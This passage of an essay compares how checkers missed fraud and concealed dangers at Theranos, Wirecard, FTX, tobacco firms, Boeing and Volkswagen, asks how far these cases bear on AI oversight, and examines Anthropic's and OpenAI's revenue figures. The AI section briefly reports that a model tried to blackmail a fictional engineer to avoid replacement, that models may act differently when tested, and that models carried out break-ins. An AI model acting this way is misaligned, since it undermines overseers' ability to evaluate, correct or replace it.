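The largest investors in Theranos could have demanded audited accounts or sent samples to another laboratory for comparison, but they did neither. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100 million investment for the family of Betsy DeVos, testified at Elizabeth Holmes's trial that they were careful not to upset her because they might lose the chance to invest. Holmes also sent investors a favourable report that carried the logo of the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer had not written it, and Holmes admitted in court that she had added the logo herself.

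The pharmacy chain Walgreens, which put Theranos testing centres in its shops, had a better chance to find out. *Bad Blood* (2018), by the reporter John Carreyrou, recounts that a laboratory consultant hired by Walgreens asked to see Theranos's lab in 2010 and was refused. He urged Walgreens to be careful, but its executives worried that a rival would get the deal. Employees also noticed problems. Tyler Shultz, a young scientist at Theranos, told Holmes in 2014 that the company's quality checks were unsound, and he reported its testing practices to New York State's health department.

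Holmes's supporters made these doubts easier to dismiss. Former secretaries of state George Shultz (Tyler's grandfather) and Henry Kissinger gave the company credibility, according to KFF Health News' *Theranos CEO To Be Barred From Company*. Magazines put Holmes on their covers, and Theranos used the coverage to raise money. The SEC alleged that the company misled investors partly through media articles (Brennan, 2018, *SEC Charges Theranos With Widespread Fraud*). Reporters had repeated what Holmes told them, and investors took the articles as independent confirmation.

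Carreyrou, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, exposed the company in October 2015. His first lead came from a pathologist and blogger who doubted Holmes's claims, and former employees then told him how the laboratory worked. The company's lawyers threatened several of them. Federal laboratory inspectors had arrived in September, after another former employee, Erika Cheung, complained to their agency. They found problems serious enough to endanger patients, and in 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's licence.

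An earlier inspection had not found these problems because Theranos had decided what the inspector would see. *Bad Blood* describes a state inspector's visit in 2013, when the company showed her a room of conventional machines but not the one downstairs that held its own devices.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, joined the country's main share index in 2018. Its books listed €1.9 billion in bank accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its total assets. In June 2020, the company said the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. Its chief executive, Markus Braun, denied wrongdoing when his trial began in 2022 and blamed others for taking money from the company.

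The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts every year up to 2018. Auditors normally write directly to the bank to confirm a cash balance, because forged documents can fool even a careful auditor. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that, for the years 2016 to 2018, EY had not done this with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. It had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly looked after the accounts. EY replied that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving many parties.

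Warnings about Wirecard began in 2015, when the *Financial Times* published a series of articles questioning its accounts. In 2016, short sellers accused the company of illegal dealings. In January 2019, the newspaper reported allegations of fraud at Wirecard's Singapore office, based on documents from an insider, and the share price fell sharply.

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded by acting against Wirecard's critics. In February 2019 it banned traders from opening new bets against the company for two months, its first such ban for a single company, according to BusinessLive's *Germany bans Wirecard 'shorting' as prosecutors probe journalist* (2019). BaFin went ahead despite objections from Germany's central bank, according to a *Financial Times* article excerpted by De Masi (2020). In April, BaFin filed criminal complaints against short sellers and two *Financial Times* reporters.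 A surveillance unit at the Frankfurt exchange had already reviewed more than half of the trading in Wirecard's shares and found no clear sign of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). BaFin had access to other trading data, so the review alone does not prove that its complaints were baseless. Prosecutors dropped their case against the reporters in 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

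Germany had also split the job of checking companies' accounts between two bodies. A private panel, FREP, examined them first and depended on companies to cooperate. BaFin had legal powers but usually waited for the panel. BaFin also supervised Wirecard's small banking subsidiary as a bank but treated the parent as a technology company. The European Union's markets authority, ESMA (2020), found weaknesses in the panel's procedures, in both bodies' monitoring of the market and in BaFin's independence from companies and the government. Giegold (2020), a German member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the review did not cover the trading ban or the complaints against journalists.

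A special audit that Wirecard commissioned to clear its name led to its collapse. The company hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to carry out the audit after the *Financial Times* published more documents in October 2019. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the cash existed. EY then pressed for proof, and two banks in the Philippines told EY that documents showing Wirecard's balances were fake.

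### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, assured customers that their deposits were safe, but he let Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, borrow those deposits without the usual limits. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later.

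FTX had raised nearly $2 billion from investors, including the venture capital firm Sequoia and Singapore's state investment company, Temasek. Temasek said it had spent about eight months examining FTX and had read audited accounts that showed a profit, but it still lost its entire $275 million investment. In 2024, the SEC alleged that Prager Metis, which audited FTX's international business, had not understood the risks created by FTX's relationship with Alameda. Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying this.

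FTX's investors knew that the same man owned the exchange and one of its largest traders, which was a serious conflict of interest. In August 2022, the US agency that insures bank deposits ordered FTX's American business to stop suggesting that its customers had this insurance. The short seller Marc Cohodes also publicly questioned FTX's business before it failed. Unlike the warnings about Madoff, none of these warning signs amounted to a case that customers' money was missing.

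Bankman-Fried's reputation discouraged harder questions. In August 2022, *Fortune* put him on its cover and asked whether he was the next Warren Buffett. The next month, Sequoia published an admiring profile on its website that described how he won over its partners on a video call while playing a computer game. Sequoia removed the profile after FTX collapsed.

The trade publication CoinDesk set off FTX's collapse on 2 November 2022 by reporting on a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets, about $5.8 billion was FTT, a token FTX had created. The token's price depended on confidence in FTX, and Alameda could not have sold so much of it without driving the price down. CoinDesk had not shown that customers' money was missing. But four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said Binance would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits.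 FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

### Testing the explanations

Six explanations come up repeatedly in accounts of these failures. The table shows how well each fits the evidence from the five cases.

| Explanation | Enron | Madoff | Theranos | Wirecard | FTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company paid the checker | Yes, for the auditor; analysts' banks wanted its business | Yes, for the auditor; no, for the SEC | No, for investors | Yes, for EY; no, for BaFin | Yes, for the auditors; no, for investors |
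| Checkers relied on the company's own documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkers believed someone else had checked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Checkers lacked expertise | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, according to the SEC |
| Checkers deferred to an admired founder or company | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkers or the company were hostile to critics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, most of all | Little evidence |

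The well-known conflict over pay fits Andersen well, but it cannot explain the SEC's treatment of Madoff, BaFin's treatment of Wirecard or the decisions of investors who put their own money into Theranos and FTX. Investors in start-ups do face a related pressure, because a popular founder can choose whose money to take. Peterson's worry about upsetting Holmes is an example.

The explanation that best fits all five cases is reliance on evidence supplied by the company itself. The SEC examined records that Madoff supplied, EY accepted papers from Wirecard's side, and investors in Theranos judged the technology from demonstrations that the company staged. Checks that did not depend on the company worked much better. When Google's venture capital arm was considering Theranos, it sent an employee to a Walgreens shop for a blood test. Staff there wanted to draw blood from a vein, not just a finger,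 and the firm decided not to invest. The check cost almost nothing, and Theranos had no chance to prepare for it, as with the repeat measurements in the Gujarat pollution trial.

Investors and regulators also trusted others to have checked, which made the reliance on documents worse. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors about the SEC's examinations, and that some then invested because the agency had found no fraud, so the failed examinations did more harm than no examinations would have. At Enron, the SEC trusted auditors, while investors trusted auditors, analysts and the SEC. Temasek could read FTX's audited accounts, but they were only as reliable as the auditor. At Wirecard, investors could take BaFin's ban as a sign that the regulator had looked into the allegations and disbelieved them, though it is hard to know how many did.

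Lack of expertise mattered most when the fraud was technical, but the decisive check was often simple. Asking the depository whether Madoff owned the shares he claimed required no understanding of options, though expertise would have helped the SEC's staff see why the question was urgent. The analysts who covered Enron specialized in energy companies, and several admitted that they could not work out how it made its money. They recommended the shares anyway, so more knowledge would not have been enough without a reason to act on it.

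Deference to founders is harder to test, because people rarely admit that a reputation swayed them. The evidence is strongest for Theranos and FTX, where investors described their own admiration. At Wirecard, people deferred mostly to the company, one of the few German technology firms to become a global success. Admiration also affected how people judged critics. Markopolos's arithmetic did not depend on who he was, but in 2005 an SEC investigator wrote of having "some qualms" about him as "a self identified independent fraud analyst", according to Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009).

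Regulators had some reason to distrust short sellers, because spreading false rumours to push a price down is a crime. But BaFin wrongly treated a critic's motive as evidence that the criticism was false. Cohodes, speaking of Wirecard in GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*, called this "messenger shooting". BaFin could have investigated the short sellers' trades and Wirecard's bank balances at the same time.

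### Hindsight and selection

Warning signs look clearer after a fraud is exposed. Curt Launer, an analyst who recommended Enron until days before its bankruptcy, told the Senate that hindsight gave people a view he had never had. Chanos and Off Wall Street had concluded from the same public filings that Enron's shares were overvalued, which weakens his defence. But overvaluation is much easier to show than fraud.

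Regulators also receive many false warnings. Suppose that 1 in 100 investment advisers is a fraud, and that outsiders report 90% of the frauds but also 5% of the honest advisers. Among 10,000 advisers, they would report 90 frauds and 495 honest advisers, so about 85% of the warnings would be wrong. The SEC could not investigate every warning at length. It had 425 staff to examine about 11,300 advisers and more than 4,600 funds (Donohue, Richards and colleagues, 2009, *Testimony Concerning Investor Protection and Securities Fraud*).

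The SEC spent time on five separate inquiries into Madoff without asking an independent record-keeper about a sample of his trades, the one check that would have settled the matter, so scarce staff do not excuse its handling of the case. If most warnings are false, a regulator needs quick tests like this to separate the frauds from the rest. Kotz was considering recommending that examiners make this check whenever they face specific allegations of fraud.

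Selection is a more serious problem than hindsight. People remember these five cases because gatekeepers failed in them, often for years. Successes get less attention, since an investor who turns down a dishonest founder rarely announces it. Kotz found that several private firms, which had no power to demand documents, looked at Madoff's strategy and decided not to invest. Most of them had little reason to tell anyone else.

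Many honest companies also have the features in the table. Nearly all listed companies pay their auditors, and many admired founders run sound businesses. Even most of Andersen's former clients did not have to significantly correct their accounts after the Enron scandal. The five cases therefore show how oversight can fail, but not how much any one condition raises the risk. The Gujarat trial gives better evidence about payment and repeat checks, but a similar trial on deference to famous founders would be hard to run.

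The best-known frauds are also unusual in that they ended in a shortage of cash. Madoff and FTX could not meet withdrawals, while Enron and Wirecard collapsed once lenders lost confidence. A company that exaggerates its revenue in one bad year, raises money using that figure and then grows enough to reach it may never face such a shortage.

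## Why did regulators miss dangers that companies concealed?

Frauds such as Madoff's often end when the cash runs out. But a company that hides a danger in a real product can keep selling it at a profit for decades, so someone has to discover the danger. American cigarette makers, Boeing and Volkswagen withheld facts about how their products behaved. Lawyers, prosecutors and congressional investigators later obtained internal records from these companies, so outsiders can now compare what employees knew with what the companies told regulators.

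### Tobacco

Scientists outside the industry linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950 by comparing the habits of patients with and without the disease. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm the link for heavy, long-term smokers. In January 1954, R.J. Reynolds and most of its competitors placed an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. The companies told readers that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

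Tobacco companies knew more about nicotine than outsiders did. Brown & Williamson had research on the drug from its British parent company, and in 1963 its chief lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote in a memo that "nicotine is addictive". The company considered giving the research to the committee preparing the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, but decided against it. The committee's 1964 report concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but it classed smoking as a habit, not an addiction. The Surgeon General did not call nicotine addictive until 1988. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

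Some of the companies' own scientists tried to publish their findings. In the early 1980s, Victor DeNoble of Philip Morris showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug can be addictive. A journal accepted his paper, but Philip Morris made him withdraw it and closed his laboratory in 1984. A confidentiality agreement kept him from discussing the work publicly for another ten years.

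No federal agency could have demanded that laboratory's results. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over cigarettes, and Congress did not grant it any until 2009. The government's test for tar and nicotine used a machine that smoked cigarettes in puffs of a fixed size. Manufacturers put tiny holes in their filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke that the machine collected. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips and drew harder, so they inhaled much more tar than the official figures.

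A leak and lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' records. Merrell Williams, who sorted documents for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages. In 1994, copies reached Congress, reporters and a university researcher. Minnesota's attorney general sued the industry the same year and used the court's powers to obtain more than 30 million pages. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for about fifty years about disease, addiction and "light" cigarettes. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

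### Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers, unlike cigarette makers, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

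Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The law lets the FAA delegate checks to "authorised representatives", who work for the manufacturer but act on the agency's behalf. Delegation was supposed to cover familiar, low-risk parts of a design and free the FAA's engineers to examine new or critical ones. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to supervise some 1,500 representatives.

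There is a good case for delegation, since a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than anyone else. Aviation regulators around the world rely on them. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the committee's staff argued that this record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. An earlier audit by the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often identified minor problems, such as paperwork errors, instead of serious safety risks.

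Boeing's representatives also had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

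The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several things that Boeing employees knew and apparently did not pass on:

- In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test.
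- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016, a representative questioned what would happen if the sensor failed or MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

Boeing did not have to give the FAA the simulator result, and the committee's staff acknowledged that not every omission they documented broke a rule. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote it, often in angry language. But the delegation figures come from the inspector general and the account of the simulator test comes from Boeing's own documents, so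 neither depends on the staff's politics.

Prosecutors investigated a narrower deception. Boeing had told the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need that MCAS could activate only in a rare high-speed manoeuvre. It then redesigned the software to work at nearly all speeds, including take-off and landing speeds. In November 2016, one of its technical pilots noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that the two men then concealed the change from the training group, which agreed to leave MCAS out of its report. Pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS either.

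Other Boeing employees had told FAA staff about the redesign, but those staff worked on whether the plane was airworthy, and the FAA's training group lacked the information. Similarly, one SEC office examined Madoff without knowing that another was also examining him. Prosecutors concluded that the misconduct at Boeing was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it, but House staff described a "culture of concealment". The accounts differ partly because prosecutors were looking for a crime, while House staff also counted warnings that employees had no legal duty to pass on.

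The case ended without a conviction. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, in March 2022, according to a note on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. In 2024, prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. The company agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The government then agreed to a deal without a plea, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said he had no power to refuse, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

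Boeing's fine in 2021 was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. Boeing also had to pay $500 million to the victims' families and $1.77 billion to airlines, and the grounding of the fleet cost it far more. These larger costs came from the crashes, so Boeing would probably have paid much less if the FAA had discovered the deception before any plane crashed.

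### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official American emissions tests, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Carmakers run most of these tests themselves and report the results, and the government repeats only some of them. In the laboratory, the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds, so the car can speed up and slow down for many minutes with the steering wheel barely moving. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, software in the cars detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. It turned the emission controls fully on when the readings matched a test and weakened them when they didn't.

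American law calls such software a defeat device. According to court filings by the U.S. Department of Justice, carmakers had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about any control that changed how the emission system worked, and justify it. The rule depended on the carmaker's honesty, because the EPA could not judge a control it did not know existed.

A few engineers at West Virginia University discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions without looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had hired them to test three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, hoping to show that diesels built for strict American rules ran cleanly. The engineers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads, including a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35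 times the legal limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could comply on the road and that the equipment was probably not at fault.

The engineers published their results in May 2014 but could not explain why the Volkswagens polluted so much. California's air regulator and the EPA questioned the company, which blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. According to The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), prosecutors alleged that Volkswagen knew the recall was fraudulent because it left the defeat device in place. California retested repaired cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much.

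Volkswagen admitted the cheat in September 2015, about 16 months after the study came out and after regulators had said they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. The threat worked because a carmaker cannot sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the EPA. The first cars with the device were 2009 models, so the cheat had lasted more than six years.

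Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, or roughly $7,300 a car before the cost of buybacks. A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would begin screening cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

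### Data, borrowed engineers and recognisable tests

In all three industries, the company had the most important data and decided who saw it. Outsiders could detect the harm from smoking by counting patients, so they discovered it early despite the industry's denials. They could not easily discover what the companies knew about nicotine, and the 1964 committee reached a milder conclusion without that research. The FAA had the right to demand almost anything from Boeing, but its staff could not ask for the simulator test without knowing it existed. Requiring companies to report certain results unprompted would solve this problem better than giving regulators the power to request them.

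Regulators borrow a company's engineers because they cannot hire enough of their own. This creates a different weakness from an auditor's dependence on fees. Arthur Andersen could have dropped Enron as a client, but a Boeing engineer representing the FAA risked a career by displeasing Boeing. Some of these representatives were competent enough to notice the dangers of MCAS. They raised their concerns with colleagues, and nothing required them to go further. Delegation might have worked much better if they had been required to report every unresolved safety concern to the FAA.

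A product can also pass a test without being safe if its maker knows exactly what the test involves. Volkswagen wrote software to detect the test, while cigarette makers exploited the difference between a machine's puff and a person's. Both official tests were precise and repeatable, which helped in comparing products fairly but also made the tests easy to design around. The road measurements in West Virginia's study were less repeatable because traffic, hills and weather varied, but those variations were far too small to explain a discrepancy of 15 times or more.

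### How far the comparison with AI goes

Anderljung and colleagues compared AI developers with all three industries. They used the Volkswagen case to argue that standard tests of AI models are easy to game, so testers should explore a model freely and earn rewards for finding faults. The West Virginia study supports free exploration, because its engineers succeeded by departing from the official procedure. The study is weaker evidence for rewards, since the engineers had no reason to want Volkswagen to fail. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics and policy experts wrote at the governor's request, also drew on the history of tobacco to argue for more transparency from AI developers.

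Boeing was certainly in a hurry with the 737 MAX, but it had the alarming simulator result more than four years before the FAA approved the plane. More time would not have helped FAA staff who never saw the result. Anderljung and colleagues blamed the crashes partly on rushed certification, but their conclusion that AI models need more time for testing is less convincing.

They also proposed that more novel AI systems should face more scrutiny, and pointed out that aviation regulators already examine a new design more closely than a change to an old one. Boeing's staff exploited this rule when they planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system. An AI developer would have the same reason to call a powerful new model a minor update, so somebody other than the developer would need to decide how new a model is.

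The comparison with Volkswagen is weakest where it assumes a clear standard. The law set a numerical limit on nitrogen oxide emissions, so anyone with the right equipment could show that a Volkswagen exceeded it. AI has few such agreed safety limits. If an outsider and a developer disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, they may differ over what counts as dangerous rather than over a fact the developer has hidden. An AI model may also detect a test and behave differently without anyone having programmed it to, so different behaviour in testing and in use would not by itself prove that its developer lied.

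AI companies have also published findings that tobacco companies would probably have kept secret. In 2025, Anthropic reported that in a test, its model Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the break-ins by their models in July 2026. These disclosures count against a simple comparison with tobacco companies, which denied for decades what their own scientists believed.

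The research that AI companies publish does not show that they disclose everything. Tobacco companies also funded and published much health research while withholding the results that would have hurt them most, which outsiders identified only after obtaining internal files. Outsiders can test AI models that are already on sale, much as West Virginia University researchers tested Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road. But they have no access to a model that a company uses only internally, just as they had none to Victor DeNoble's laboratory at Philip Morris.

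## Can outsiders trust AI companies' revenue and loss figures?

Outsiders can check an AI company's accounts more easily than its unreleased models. Accounting has written rules, auditors see contracts and bank records, and investors can sue over a false filing. Even so, readers who followed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 saw figures for the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Most of them measured different things, and reporters rarely explained in their headlines what each one measured.

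### What auditors and the SEC check

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements (the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and explanatory notes) present its finances fairly, in all material respects, under accounting rules. To form this opinion, auditors test samples of transactions, ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and question managers' estimates.

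An auditor's opinion on a company's accounts does not cover run rates, customer counts, forecasts or claims about model safety. If these appear in the same document, auditors generally read them for contradictions with the accounts but do not test them.

Audits also come too late to cover a fast-growing company's latest sales. The annual accounts in Anthropic's S-1 are audited, but the figures for 2026 are not (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic's revenue from the start of 2023 to September 2026 was about $38.3 billion, and 87% of it came in the nine unaudited months. Auditors usually review interim figures by questioning managers and comparing trends, which is much less thorough than an audit.

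The SEC's staff send a company rounds of written questions about its draft registration statement until they have no more. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially in June, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and published the filing on 26 October. A company must publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of presentations to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Anthropic began its roadshow on 10 November, exactly 15 days later (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC had the document for about five months before the shares went on sale, and the public had it for just over three weeks.

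The SEC does not endorse the filings it reviews, so the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

The SEC publishes its questions and the company's answers no sooner than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest, so in early December outsiders could not yet read what SEC staff had asked about its revenue.

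Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results because the first public version of its S-1 left them out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that 26 days was too short to prepare full quarterly statements to S-1 standard, and predicted that the next amendment would include them. Anthropic filed that amendment a week after the first public version, with third-quarter results close to those the press had already reported.

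### Liability for a false registration statement

The Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a registration statement without proving intent. They can sue the company, its directors, the underwriters, the executives who signed the statement and the auditor, though the auditor is liable only for the part it certified.

Suppose an investor bought Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83 and sold them at $60 after news broke that a figure had been overstated. The claim would be worth up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. No investor could recover more than the offering price of $83 a share. Investors must sue within three years of the offering.

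This liability extends to figures that no auditor has checked. Anthropic's filing has a place for its run-rate revenue, and investors could sue if that figure were materially false, just as they could over audited revenue. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

Before it filed an S-1, Anthropic published its run rates in announcements about fundraising and partnerships. Investors who relied on a false run rate would generally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless. The programmer Willison (2026) argued that the figures were trustworthy anyway, because lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud and because the S-1 would soon reveal the real numbers. The first reason is weak, since the law against fraud did not stop Theranos. The second is better, because Anthropic's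 managers knew that an auditor and the SEC's staff would soon see the accounts.

### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Recognised revenue is revenue a company has earned in a past period under accounting rules. The table shows a company that earns $100 million in January and $20 million more in each following month.

| Month | Revenue in the month | Run rate (month × 12) | Recognised revenue since 1 January |
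|---|---|---|---|
| January | $100 million | $1,200 million | $100 million |
| April | $160 million | $1,920 million | $520 million |
| July | $220 million | $2,640 million | $1,120 million |
| October | $280 million | $3,360 million | $1,900 million |
| December | $320 million | $3,840 million | $2,520 million |

In December, the company can truthfully report a run rate of $3.84 billion, about 50% more than its revenue that year. As a forecast, that figure would be too low if the company kept growing at the same pace, since its revenue the next year would be $5.4 billion, and too high if customers left in January.

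OpenAI's figures for 2025 show the same gap. It recognised $13.07 billion in revenue that year, while its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. The two numbers are compatible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion a year later. Without Anthropic's share, OpenAI's grew from about $5.5 billion to $21 billion. If that growth had been even, OpenAI's revenue for the year would have been about $13.25 billion. Real growth is never that even, so the close match is partly luck, but nothing in the recognised figure suggests that OpenAI exaggerated its annualised revenue.

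Accounting rules do not define run rate, so each company can choose its own formula. Anthropic adds 13 times its last 28 days of usage-based sales to 12 times a month of subscriptions, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column by Karen Kwok quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which draws on the technology site The Information.

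Both formulas turn a brief surge into a large annual number. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Customers can cut their usage at any time. An unnamed consultant told Axios, in a story Willison repeated, that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to set limits for its staff. If the story is true, that one mistake would have added as much as $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run rate.

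Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was reporting run rates "on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit", according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. Auditors do not give opinions on run rates, so the remark is best understood as a complaint about missing standards, not as evidence that either company's arithmetic was wrong.

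### The $5 billion dispute

In March 2026, Anthropic was suing the US Department of Defense. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, swore in a statement dated 9 March that the company's revenue "to date" exceeded $5 billion. Six days earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) had reported a run rate above $19 billion for the company.

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, listed the run rates that Anthropic had announced or the press had reported since January 2025. He divided each by 12 to get a monthly figure, estimated the months in between, and got a total of $6.66 billion, well above $5 billion. flyingpenguin's *Where's Ed*, a blog post about his work, concluded that Anthropic had inflated its run rates by 25% to 35%. It also argued that the run rates from December to early March alone implied $4.25 billion in revenue,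 which would leave less than $750 million for the company's entire earlier history.

Reuters Breakingviews reported a simpler explanation, according to a forum thread started by latinodev. A person familiar with the matter said the $5 billion covered recognised revenue from 2023 to the end of December 2025. If so, Rao's figure left out more than two months of very fast growth.

Anthropic's S-1 made it possible to test both accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the S-1 shows revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. These figures add up to $5.012 billion, which fits the explanation in Reuters almost exactly.

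The accusation also fails for 2025. Carrying each run rate on Zitron's list forward until the next one gives revenue of about $4 billion for the year. The audited figure is about 15% higher than that, but it would have been lower if the run rates had been inflated. The 2026 figures also fit the run rates, though they are unaudited.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rates announced or reported |
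|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion | $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, $30 billion on 6 April |
| Second | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion in May |
| Third | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion by the end of July |

Zitron later wrote in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, published in Where's Your Ed At, that the company's quarterly revenue was "tough to reconcile" with its run rates. But Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to around $30 billion during the first quarter, and its revenue for that quarter was equivalent to $18.9 billion a year, about halfway between the two.

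Rao's wording was loose. Anthropic had probably earned between $7 billion and $8.5 billion in total by 9 March, so most readers would have misunderstood "to date". "Exceeding $5 billion" was still literally true, and it made the company look smaller than it was. Zitron had reason to ask about the gap, since no outsider could see the accounts in March, but it was a mistake to treat the figure as an exact total up to the day Rao signed.

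Some leaked figures also proved accurate, although Albergotti (2026) warned from experience that leaked numbers "hardly ever match up" once a company goes public. In August, Fortune (2026) cited documents for investors in reporting that Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, and the S-1 confirmed both figures. These documents were written shortly before the filing, so their accuracy is weaker evidence that earlier leaks were accurate.

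### Gross and net revenue

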